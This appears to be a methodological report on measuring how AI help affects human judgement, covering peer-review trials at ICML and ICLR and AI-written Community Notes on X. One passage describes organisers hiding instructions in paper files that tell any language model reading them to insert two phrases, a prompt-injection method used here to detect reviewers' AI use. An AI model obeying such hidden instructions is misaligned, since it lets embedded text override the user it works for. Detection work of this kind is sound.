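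Researchers also often chose the AI's errors. Loconte's group fixed the AI's accuracy and randomised its confidence, Rastogi's group reversed predictions, and Alessa's group selected distorted summaries. These choices make effects easier to detect, but the effect sizes don't carry over to a platform where errors are rarer or less obvious. Jain and colleagues came closer to real use by testing a working AI on a realistic sample of Gemini's answers, which is a good reason to give their results more weight.

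Most participants had little time to learn what the AI was good at. Some judged only ten accounts or 36 student records, and Loconte's participants had to take the AI's accuracy largely on trust. Jain's later waves suggest that the effects of AI help can change as raters gain experience. A single session can't show whether, over several months, a moderator would learn which topics the AI gets wrong or see so many correct verdicts that she stops checking.

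Finally, participants had no reputation to protect. A volunteer fact-checker may lose standing if others reject her ratings, and a moderator may have to explain a decision to an angry user. These risks could make people check the AI's rating more carefully. They could also make people more likely to accept it, because a mistake made by following the AI may be easier to excuse than one made by overruling it.

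## Randomised experiments on live platforms

An operator can avoid most of these differences by experimenting on its own users, who judge real items with their usual knowledge and motivation. But the operator has much less control than it would in a laboratory, because users see each other's ratings, bring their own AI tools and ignore instructions. Their verdicts also affect people who never agreed to take part.

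### Randomising users, items or both

The operator first has to decide whether to randomise users or items. If it randomises users, each volunteer either always sees the AI signal or never does. This constant exposure suits the study of slow effects, such as whether a volunteer stops checking after the AI has been right for months. If the operator randomises items, either everyone who judges a post sees the signal or nobody does. The operator can then compare finished verdicts as well as individual votes, which suits a platform that publishes one verdict per item.

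When a platform randomises items, the same person works with AI on some posts and without it on others. She may learn from the AI what spam looks like and apply this to posts without a signal, which makes the AI's effect look smaller than it is. She may also take a missing signal to mean, for instance, that the AI found nothing wrong. Telling users that the platform withholds some signals at random should reduce this second problem.

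Platforms can also randomise each combination of user and item. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, designed its 2026 experiment on AI-assisted reviewing this way. For each paper, a participating reviewer gets one of three conditions at random: no assistance, a language model with minimal guidance, or the same model with more structured guidance. The researchers can then compare each reviewer's assisted and unassisted reviews, so differences in strictness between reviewers affect the results less. The risk is again that reviewers carry habits from one condition into another.

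### The holdout group and the versions of the signal

The operator needs to set aside a holdout group before launch, because once everyone has the AI signal, there is no one left to compare them with. It needs to keep that group after launch because both the model and the users' habits will change.

People in a holdout group may still use AI. A volunteer who doesn't see the platform's AI rating can still paste the post into a chatbot. The experiment then compares judgements made with the platform's rating to judgements made with whatever AI tools people already use. That comparison may be more useful for deciding whether to launch a feature, but it doesn't measure the difference from unaided judgement.

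Among users who get a signal, the operator can vary when it appears and what it contains. For example, it could show the signal before or after the user's first look, with either a verdict or quoted evidence, which makes four versions. If it assigns users evenly to the four versions, half see the signal early and half see a verdict, so it can estimate the average effects of timing and content from the same sample. Detecting a difference between the effect of timing for verdicts and its effect for evidence takes about four times as many judgements as detecting an average effect of the same size.

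The last choice is whether to record an initial judgement. Asking for one may change the answer, as an earlier section explained, so the operator should ask only a random subset of users. Asking a self-selected group produces weaker data. For example, the *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, requires reviewers who use a language model to write or edit a review to also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves. The organisers can then compare the two, but only for reviewers who chose to use AI. The policy also treats a substantial mismatch between the two texts as misrepresentation, so a reviewer whose opinion changed after talking to a model has a reason to adjust the "original" to fit. The records would then understate the AI's influence.

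### When the holdout group sees the AI's effects

The AI can influence people in a holdout group who don't see its output, because they see ratings from people who do. This *spillover* usually makes the two groups look too similar.

Suppose users would give an app 4 stars on average without any outside influence, but the AI gives it 2. Everyone sees the average of earlier ratings and gives it a weight of 0.3 in their own rating. A random half of users also see the AI's rating and give it a weight of 0.2. The displayed average settles at 3.71. Users who see the AI's rating submit 3.51 on average and the others submit 3.91, so the operator measures an effect of 0.40 stars. But showing the AI's rating to everyone would lower the app's average by 0.57 stars, from 4.00 to 3.43. Comparing the two groups misses 30% of this effect because both see a displayed average that the AI has already lowered.

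Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If Wikipedia editors with AI scores reach the vandalism first, the editors in the holdout group have less left to revert and look less productive than they would on a wiki where nobody had the scores.

The operator can fix this by randomising whole items, so that everyone who contributes to an app's rating is in the same condition. In the example, the operator would then see averages of 3.43 and 4.00. If influence also spreads between items, as it does when editors compete for the same edits, the operator has to randomise whole communities, such as forums or language editions. An experiment on 20 forums has only 20 units to randomise, however many posts the forums contain, so its estimates are less precise and one unusual forum can distort the result.

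An operator can measure the spillover by randomly assigning each item to one of three settings: no users see the AI signal, half see it, or all see it. The spillover is the difference between users who don't see the signal on items where half do and users on items where nobody does, because these two groups differ only in whether other people saw it.

### Random votes on a news site

The model for field tests of a displayed rating's influence is a 2013 experiment that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported in *Social influence bias*. It didn't involve AI. Over five months, the researchers altered the ratings of comments on a social news site that they couldn't name for legal reasons. Of the 101,281 comments that MIT News says the experiment covered, some started with an artificial up-vote, some started with an artificial down-vote, and the rest served as a comparison.

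The random assignment was essential. A comment with a high rating may keep attracting up-votes simply because it is good, as Taylor (2013) points out in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. The artificial votes were assigned regardless of quality, so any later difference between the groups must come from those votes.

The first person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untreated one, and the final ratings of up-voted comments were 25% higher on average. Down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also more up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two cancelled out. This resembles the laboratory result that high anchors raised consumer ratings while low ones had no effect. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news, so an operator who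 tests an AI rating in one category shouldn't assume the result holds in another.

A rating can rise because people change their minds or because different people vote. The researchers could examine both explanations because they observed the same users many times and knew when someone had seen a comment and not voted. Taylor reports little evidence that the artificial votes attracted a different kind of voter. Within groups of similar users, however, the share of up-votes changed, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. To make the same distinction, a platform needs to record who saw an AI rating and submitted nothing.

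Later experiments on Reddit, another social news site, found a different effect of down-votes from the 2013 experiment. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, found that a random up-vote raised a post's final rating by 11.02% on average and a random down-vote lowered it by 5.15%. The way the sites rank content may explain the difference. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), which describes Reddit experiments on 93,019 posts and 128,316 comments, notes that Reddit ranks content by score, whereas the site in the 2013 experiment ranked it by time alone. A down-vote on Reddit can therefore push a post out of sight before anyone corrects it. An operator whose AI rating also affects ranking has the same difficulty separating the rating's influence on readers' judgement from its effect on what they see. To separate the two,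 the operator can randomise whether the rating is shown and, independently, whether it is used in ranking.

A platform can adapt this method to AI without fake votes by showing its real AI rating on some items and hiding it on others. To measure how much the level of the rating matters, it can also run two versions of its model and randomly choose which version's rating to display. When the two ratings differ, chance, not the item's quality, determines whether people see the higher or lower one, and both are genuine outputs.

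### Permission to use language models at ICML 2026

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers that year. Reviewers score each paper, and more senior researchers called area chairs oversee the reviews and recommend decisions.

Each reviewer worked under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

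Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and reviewers could state a preference. The organisers randomised only where this left them a choice, and they did so in two ways:

- They took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept the permissive policy and moved a random 10% of them, 1,686 papers, to the conservative one. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy.
- They took reviewers who would accept either policy and whose papers all allowed the permissive one. At random, they put 1,008 under the conservative policy and 912 under the permissive one. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews on the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each.

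| Outcome | Papers under conservative policy | Papers under permissive policy | Difference between reviews of the same paper, permissive minus conservative (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 (44 to 354) |
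| Quality as rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

The permissive policy made reviews 5.5–7% longer but had almost no effect on scores, confidence or decisions. Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher for papers under the permissive policy, but the gap halved when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length and disappeared when they compared reviews of the same paper. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS found that people rated reviews more highly when they were padded with useless text, so area chairs may partly be rewarding length.

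When the comparison is between reviewers of the same paper, those under one policy may influence those under the other, because they can read and discuss each other's reviews. Scores given after the discussion would therefore understate any effect. Comparing whole papers avoids most of this problem, but a permissive paper could also have conservative reviewers, which makes the two groups of papers more alike. Kim and colleagues found that results didn't change with the share of permissive reviewers on a paper.

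The estimate of almost no effect on acceptance rates is imprecise. The acceptance rates and the numbers of papers give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.7 to 2.7 percentage points for the difference, so the experiment cannot rule out a difference of 2 points, or about 340 of the 16,877 papers. The evidence on scores is firmer, because the interval excludes an average change of a tenth of a point, and the spread of papers' scores was similar under both policies.

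The organisers varied whether reviewers were allowed limited use of AI, but didn't give them an AI rating. Reviewers chose their own models and questions, and the permissive policy barred them from asking for the kind of assessment most likely to sway them. A platform that shows every volunteer the same AI rating therefore can't cite this trial as evidence that the rating does no harm.

### What reviewers said they did

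After the conference made its decisions, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of its reviewers and area chairs and received 1,486 valid responses. Of the reviewers who reported working under the conservative policy, 22.5% (165 of 732) said they had used a language model anyway. Of those under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% (155 of 425) reported at least one use that the policy prohibited. About a quarter of reviewers under the permissive policy had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 14.8% to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. Many blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. One wrote that the model may sometimes have influenced them "to change the final judgment".

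The organisers had also tried to detect violations directly. In the papers under the conservative policy, they hid instructions for any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its output. This flagged about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews. The method misses reviewers who rewrite the model's text or use a model without giving it the file, so it gives only a lower bound on non-compliance.

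Among reviewers who had used a model, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews, but the area chairs' ratings of the randomised reviewers showed no such improvement. The reviewers may still be right, because both randomised groups contained people who used models, and area chairs may miss improvements. But the discrepancy is another reason not to treat users' satisfaction with an AI tool as a measure of its effect on their judgements.

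### The effect of a rule and the effect of use

Because some reviewers did not comply, the trial measured the effect of being assigned to a policy, which statisticians call the *intention-to-treat* effect. It is the difference between all reviewers assigned to one policy and all those assigned to the other, whether or not they complied. This is the right figure for a conference choosing between the two policies, because some future reviewers will not comply either.

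A platform may also want to know what the AI does to people who use it. Comparing users with non-users won't answer that, because they chose for themselves. A better estimate starts from the randomised groups:

effect of use = effect of assignment / (share using AI in one group − share using AI in the other)

In the survey, reported use differed by 91.5 − 22.5 = 69 percentage points. If the policy affected review length only by changing whether people used a model, then those 69 in every 100 reviewers account for the whole average gain of 199 characters, which is 199 / 0.69, or about 288 characters each. The same division gives a difference in scores of 0.003 points, which is still close to zero, and widens the interval to about −0.10 to 0.10.

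The result applies only to people who use a model when a policy allows it and don't use one when a policy forbids it. People who would always or never use one behave the same way in both groups, so they add nothing to the difference between the groups.

The figure of 288 only illustrates the method, mainly because the 69-point gap comes from a survey of reviewers in general, not just the randomised ones. Many of those surveyed worked under the policy they had asked for. Reviewers who prefer a ban are presumably more likely to respect it, so the gap was probably smaller among the randomised reviewers, who had accepted either policy. The answers were also self-reported, and the respondents were not typical. Holders of the conference's top reviewing award made up 41% of the reviewers who answered a question about awards, compared with 25% of all reviewers, and the survey excluded anyone the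 organisers had caught breaking the rules.

For the randomised group, Kim and colleagues have only indirect evidence. They ran 500 reviews from each policy through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classed 48.2% of the conservative group's reviews and 35.4% of the permissive group's as human-written, a gap of 12.8 points. Dividing 199 characters by 0.128 instead gives about 1,555 characters per reviewer, more than five times the other estimate. This figure is no better, because Pangram would miss someone who used a model to understand a paper and then wrote every word of the review themselves.

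The method also assumes that the policy changed only whether people used a model. Reviewers under a ban may have been more careful about everything, or used models more secretly and for different tasks. A platform can avoid much of this uncertainty by supplying the AI tool and logging when people open it. The NeurIPS experiment records every exchange between reviewers and the model it provides, although reviewers could still use another model.

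### Automated feedback at ICLR 2025

A trial at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had better records of who received the AI's output. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that read each new review alongside the submitted paper and suggested improvements to the review. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The system ran five language-model steps in sequence and discarded feedback that failed automated quality tests. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the suggestions appeared as a comment that only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see. The reviewer could ignore the suggestions.

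The organisers randomly assigned each paper to one of three groups, in which none, half or all of its reviews would get feedback. They selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as a comparison. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The system found nothing to improve in 2,692 of the others, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the quality tests.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the comparison group. This comparison slightly breaks the randomisation because it excludes reviews that the system skipped as already good from the feedback group, but keeps similar reviews in the comparison group. Even if none of the skipped reviewers made changes, 22.4% of all reviews selected for feedback would have been revised, so assignment to feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

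Selection for feedback also made reviews 14 words longer on average. Since 84% of the selected reviews received feedback and none of the others did, the effect per review that received it is 14 / 0.84, or about 17 words. The 84% comes from the system's own records, so this estimate is much more reliable than the one for ICML. Thakkar and colleagues also report that reviewers who revised after receiving feedback added 80 words, compared with 2 for those who didn't revise. This comparison isn't randomised, because reviewers chose whether to revise. Those who submitted early were more likely to do so, and they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

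The evidence on quality is similarly selective, because Thakkar and colleagues compared original and revised reviews only where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89% of 100 pairs. This shows that reviews improve when people take the advice, but it doesn't measure how much the average review gained from the system.

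The feedback made no statistically significant difference to average changes in scores. Among papers with at least one review selected for feedback, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of papers with none. That difference isn't statistically significant either, but if the three groups were equal in size, the confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the effect could still be large enough to matter to authors. A higher acceptance rate also wouldn't show that decisions had improved, because peer review has no ready ground truth. In a 2014 experiment that Thakkar and colleagues cite, two independent NeurIPS committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers they both judged.

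The three-way split could have revealed spillover between reviewers. A clearer review may lead the authors to improve their paper, which could then affect the other reviewers. Thakkar and colleagues could have tested for this by taking the papers where half the reviewers got feedback and comparing the other half's reviews with reviews of papers where nobody got feedback, but they report no such comparison.

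The AI again gave no score. It didn't see the reviewer's scores, and it was instructed to leave them alone and help reviewers express the points they had already made. Together, the two conference trials suggest that help with reading and writing can change the text of a judgement while barely changing the average verdict. Neither trial tested an AI that gives the verdict first.

### How many judgements a trial needs

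A trial that is too small will often miss a real effect, and the operator may take the lack of a clear result as proof of safety. To compare two accuracy rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of judgements needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If unaided volunteers are right 70% of the time and the operator wants to detect whether the AI lowers this to 68%, it needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2176) / 0.0004, or about 8,400 judgements per group. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple that number.

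To measure whether people follow the AI when it is wrong, the operator can use only judgements on items the AI gets wrong. If these are 20% of all items, the operator still needs 8,400 judgements on them in each group, so it needs 42,000 judgements per group in total, five times as many. If each judgement concerns a different item, it also needs five times as many items.

The effect on those items may be much larger than two points, in which case the experiment would need fewer judgements. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% takes about 1,400 judgements on those items, or 6,900 across all items. In the earlier example with 1,000 posts, where bad advice halved volunteers' accuracy, a couple of hundred judgements per group would probably be enough. An operator should therefore decide in advance the smallest harm it wants to detect.

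The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but one person's judgements resemble each other. If users make m judgements each and the operator randomises users, it should multiply the sample by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation in correctness between two judgements by the same user. With 20 judgements per user and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The operator then needs about 16,400 judgements per group, from 820 users. Asking each user for 100 judgements instead would raise the factor to 5.95, and each group would still need about 500 users.

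The correction is smaller for the AI's errors because each user sees fewer of them. Someone who makes 20 judgements will see about four items the AI gets wrong, so the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.05, or 1.15. This raises the 42,000 judgements to about 48,300 per group, from roughly 2,400 users.

If the operator randomises items, the same formula applies with m as the number of judgements per item. The correlation between judgements of the same item may be much higher, because almost everyone misjudges some posts. Having both groups judge the same items removes much of this variation, as in the ICML comparison within papers, but it brings back the risk of spillover if the groups can see each other's ratings.

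A holdout group can be smaller than the group with the AI signal. To match the precision of two groups of 8,400 judgements each, a platform that holds out 10% of its users needs about 4,700 judgements in the holdout group and 42,000 outside it. The total is larger, but most of those users would have had the AI signal anyway. However, a small holdout group limits how much precision the platform can gain by adding data outside it. ICML's comparison of 1,686 papers with 15,191 was about as precise as one with 3,000 on each side, and adding more papers to the larger group would barely have improved it.

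### Withholding help and showing errors

Before a trial, the operator doesn't know whether the AI helps. In the laboratory study of fact-checking, some kinds of AI help made raters less accurate when the AI was wrong. Launching to everyone exposes more people to that risk and leaves no way to measure it. If the AI does help, withholding it from a holdout group seems unfair to those users, and people whose posts they judge may suffer from the extra mistakes. The case for a holdout group therefore weakens as evidence of a benefit accumulates, so the operator should decide beforehand what result would end the trial and when to check for it. Checking every day and stopping at the first significant difference would produce far more false alarms than the nominal 5%.

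The risk often falls on people other than the participants. A volunteer can agree to work without AI, but the volunteer's decisions affect authors or people who have posted videos. ICML let authors insist on the conservative policy and did not override anyone's stated preference, while NeurIPS asks both reviewers and authors for consent. Requiring consent can bias the sample, because people who agree may differ from people who don't. ICML's randomised reviewers were only about 11% of those on its main track, and Kim and colleagues warn that they weren't a representative sample.

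Measuring overreliance requires cases in which the AI is wrong, but the operator doesn't have to create them. The operator can run its AI as usual, determine the correct answers for a random sample of cases afterwards, and correct any wrong verdicts it finds. This way, the operator never knowingly shows anyone an error.

Some operators may also want to audit people's judgement by showing them AI outputs known to be false, but this is harder to justify. Suppose a platform knows that its AI has wrongly accused a user of posting hate speech, and it shows moderators the accusation to see whether they agree. If they do, an innocent user loses a post for the sake of a measurement. The platform can avoid this by using cases it has already settled, or by not acting on the moderators' verdicts. It should also tell the moderators afterwards that the accusation was false, so that they don't carry a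 false belief into their next case. Artificial votes like those in the 2013 experiment raise a similar problem, because readers take them for real opinions and a down-vote attaches to a real person's comment.

Punishing people for using AI can also make its use harder to measure. ICML used hidden phrases to identify 398 reviewers who had broken its rules on AI use and had also submitted papers, and it rejected 497 of their papers without review. The penalty may have been fair, but people who expect to be punished will hide their AI use, so the operator's records will be least accurate for those who broke the rules. An operator who wants accurate data can keep the experiment's logs separate from its disciplinary process and tell users this before they start.

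## Observing deployed systems: AI-written notes on X and AI reviews at conferences

When an operator launches AI without a holdout group, researchers have to infer its influence from records of ordinary use. Community Notes suits this approach because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that turns ratings into verdicts. The records cover millions of users' judgements. But AI notes were not randomly assigned to posts, which causes most of the difficulties below.

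### How Community Notes decides what to show

Enrolled volunteers earn the right to write notes by rating other people's, and can then propose a note on any post. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X shows the note beneath the post if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

To find such notes, an algorithm fits this model to the ratings:

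rating ≈ baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The model that scores notes on X estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this viewpoint closely follows political leaning in practice. Suppose right-leaning raters give note A an average of 1.0 and left-leaning raters give it 0.2, while both sides give note B 0.7. If 90% of A's raters lean right, its plain average is 0.92, which is higher than B's 0.7. The model attributes the gap between the two sides to slant. Before it subtracts the baseline, A has 0.6 and B has 0.7, so B ranks higher.

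The algorithm also pulls a note's score towards zero when the note has few ratings. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X shows it and about five before it can be rated "not helpful". Most notes are neither shown nor rated "not helpful". R Street Institute found that 79.5% of the human notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 were still waiting for more ratings.

### The interface for AI writers

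Since September 2025, developers have been able to connect AI writers to Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind the AI model Grok.

A new AI writer must pass three checks on its 50 most recent notes before volunteers see any of them. At least 95% of the notes need working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. The third check uses a model called ClaimOpinion, which was trained on earlier ratings to predict whether people will find a note helpful. None of the checks tests whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 published notes, and 19 of those were still active in June 2026.

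Once admitted, a writer has a daily quota that depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

A hit rate of 10% allows an AI writer 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. AI writers can also choose only from lists of posts on which users have asked for a note or shown other signs of doubt, such as asking Grok whether a post is true. Writers with a good record get longer lists with fresher posts, but a smaller share of those posts need a note.

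X uses purple text on the rating form to tell volunteers that AI wrote a note. This is good disclosure, but it means that a rating combines someone's opinion of the note with their opinion of AI. R Street Institute acknowledges that it couldn't tell whether raters treat a note differently when they know AI wrote it. X could find out by randomly hiding the label on a small sample, though raters would have to agree to that beforehand.

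The largest AI writer is SpaceXAI's own *Community Writer*. It uses past ratings at almost every stage:

- A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a shown note, and the writer skips many of the others.
- Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes. One of them has had extra training on notes that people previously found helpful.
- Several filters discard weak drafts. One predicts whether raters will approve the note, and another compares it with recent successes and failures.
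- After publication, a deletion model checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The Community Writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers and faces the same checks and quotas.

### Who runs the AI writers

Outsiders took a long time to learn who ran the busiest accounts. In November 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than anyone else. By the following May, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, which described the people controlling them as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

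That description now looks wrong, or at least incomplete. Renée DiResta, who studies online rumours and runs an AI writer herself, reported in October that X itself operates the six AI writers that dominate the programme (DiResta 2026). Miller and colleagues likewise write that the Community Writer uses several accounts. The R Street Institute argues against state regulation of AI on the grounds that small operators, often individuals, deployed the most productive accounts it studied, but its data can't support that argument because it says it couldn't determine who operated them.

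Ownership of the AI writers affects measurement as well as policy. Several accounts running variants of one system are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so counting them as separate writers will overestimate the diversity of the notes. X also sets the entry checks, quotas and scoring rules, and runs the largest AI writer subject to them. X's published code lets others inspect those rules, but an evaluation of the Community Writer by its own developers still needs independent checks.

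### The operator's figures for June 2026

Miller and colleagues stopped changing the Community Writer for four weeks, from 2 to 29 June 2026, and measured what it did.

| Measure | Community Writer |
|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 41% |
| Share of all notes shown | 52% |
| Share of views of shown notes | 55% |
| Share of all ratings used | 22% |
| Posts where its note came first, among posts that also had another writer's note | 60% |

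These figures imply that the Community Writer produced nearly four times as many shown notes per rating as all other writers combined. This is a real achievement, because X can show only as many notes as volunteers have time to rate. It doesn't follow that the notes are four times as good, because the writer avoids posts that are unlikely to get a shown note and deletes failing notes before they collect more ratings. The 60% figure also excludes deleted notes.

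Among posts with a shown note, 42% had only AI notes, 30% had only human notes and 28% had both. Human writers therefore still cover many posts that AI writers miss. Miller and colleagues also report that the daily number of shown notes, from humans and AI together, rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026.

### Do AI notes add to human notes or replace them?

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as additional to human ones. When a post has only AI notes, they infer that people saw the AI's note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That may be true of many posts, but the records would look the same if volunteers never saw the post, or if an early AI note discouraged someone who would have written a better one.

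The 60% figure can't settle this because it covers only posts where both the Community Writer and someone else wrote a note. It excludes any post where the AI's note discouraged all human writers from adding their own.

Of every 100 posts with a shown note, 59 had a shown AI note. Volunteers might have covered some, all or none of those 59 without AI, so the number that got a note only because of AI could be anywhere from 0 to 59. Even if it was 0, the AI writers may have got notes onto posts sooner.

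For every 100 notes that X showed daily before AI writers arrived, it showed 186 a year later. If the Community Writer's share was still 52% in September 2026, everyone else produced about 89 of those 186. Some of the 89 came from other AI writers, so the number of human notes shown probably fell by more than 11%. AI writers would then have replaced some human notes while also increasing the total.

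Even a fall of that size might have been unrelated to AI. Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan* reported that the number of monthly note writers was down 8.4% and that the community as a whole had shrunk in 2025. AI writers were introduced only in the last third of that year, so a before-and-after comparison would include part of an older decline in their estimated effect.

R Street Institute concluded that AI notes added to human notes rather than replacing them, because human output stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output rose from 93 to 8,109. The lowest human figure is for March 2026, which the data cover only to the 23rd, so volunteers were on course to write about 73,000 that month. This is reasonable evidence that AI writers hadn't displaced many human notes by March. However, AI accounts wrote only 12.7% of notes that month, and three months later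 the Community Writer alone was writing 41%.

Counting proposed notes also misses displacement at the rating stage. Volunteers could write as many notes as before but have fewer shown because raters are busy with the AI's notes. The Community Writer's modest use of ratings limits this effect, but 22% of all ratings is still a large share when ratings are scarce.

### A holdout that would answer the question

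X could settle much of this by randomly blocking AI notes on some posts. When an AI writer is about to submit its first note on a post, the platform would occasionally save the draft and block all AI notes on that post. Blocking only the Community Writer would let other AI writers write notes there instead. If volunteers wrote notes equally often on posts with and without the block, AI notes would not be replacing human ones. If volunteers wrote more notes on the blocked posts, the difference would be the number of human notes that AI had displaced.

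The trial would be short and would withhold few notes from readers. In June, the Community Writer submitted notes on roughly 1,400 posts a day, and X showed a note on about 9% of them. Holding back 5% would affect about 70 posts a day, and readers would miss about six notes that X would otherwise have shown. If volunteers write notes on 20% of such posts when AI notes are present and on 25% when they aren't, then by the formula in the previous section X would need about 1,100 posts per group, which it would have after 16 days.

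A count of displaced notes wouldn't show whether volunteers were right that no other note was needed. To test this, independent judges could compare the notes volunteers wrote on held-back posts with the saved AI drafts, without knowing which were which. If the human notes were no better, readers lost little when volunteers stayed silent on other posts. If they were better, the early AI notes had kept volunteers from writing useful ones. A third group of posts, on which the AI's note appears a few hours late, would show whether a head start is enough for volunteers to write those notes.

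X already has the means to run this kind of test. The Community Writer randomly selected 10% of posts, and on those it could submit a second AI note alongside its first. That test compared two AI notes with one, but the dispute is about the effect of having one AI note rather than none.

Holding back posts would still not detect volunteers losing interest in the whole programme, because they would write less on both sets of posts. To detect this, X would have to randomise whole communities, such as languages. Comparing languages without randomisation would be risky because their trends can differ greatly for reasons unrelated to AI. Indicator found that the number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025 while the global community shrank.

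### Comparing AI and human notes on the same posts

Independent researchers disagree about whether X shows AI notes more often than human ones. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds from February to early May 2026 as background to a study of jointly written notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

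| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues, all posts | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, posts their AI wrote on | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the disagreement. Human notes did about twice as well on the posts in Li and Bakker's sample as across the platform. AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged, which may attract more raters and contain clearer errors. R Street's finding that X shows AI notes twice as often could therefore be due entirely to which posts the AI writes on. Li and Bakker studied one AI writer over a shorter period, so their figures can't prove this, but they show how misleading a comparison across all posts can be.

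The raw comparison between AI and human notes is biased against the AI notes. An AI writer can't see a post until enough users have flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, while AI notes received 22. Since the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, an AI note could score lower just because it was written later.

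Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first analysed all 108,169 individual ratings, allowing for differences between raters and between notes. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as better received across the political spectrum, which is generous given how small the advantage was among right-leaning raters.

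They then kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, and reran X's algorithm on those ratings. This removed the AI's disadvantage of having fewer raters, but discarded almost 90% of the data. AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes. The algorithm would have shown 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human ones, which isn't a clear difference. Both percentages are low because few ratings remained for each note.

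Comparing ratings by the same person gives a better sense of scale. People who rated both an AI note and a volunteer's note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. They preferred this AI writer's note slightly more often (15.8% of cases) than the volunteer's (13.2%). This comparison is also imperfect, because a rater may have used something they learned from the first note to judge the second.

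Some notes counted as human also involve AI. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of them cited an answer from Grok, and other volunteers may have used AI without citing it. When X announced the interface, Indicator noted that the most prolific contributor was already automated. These studies therefore compare notes from registered AI writers with notes from everyone else, and can't show what people would write without AI.

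### A success rate that deletion can raise

R Street Institute tried to work around the shortage of raters by introducing a *verdict success rate*, the share of notes rated helpful among those that received a helpful or not-helpful verdict. AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. But only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes had received a verdict, so the measure leaves out most notes of both kinds.

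A writer can also raise this rate without writing any better. Suppose 60 of its notes would get a helpful verdict and 20 a not-helpful one, for a success rate of 75%. If it deletes 15 of those 20 before the verdict, its rate rises to 92%. The Community Writer's deletion model does this for a good reason, to save volunteers' time. Miller and colleagues count deleted notes together with those rated not helpful to allow for this, and anyone comparing writers should do the same.

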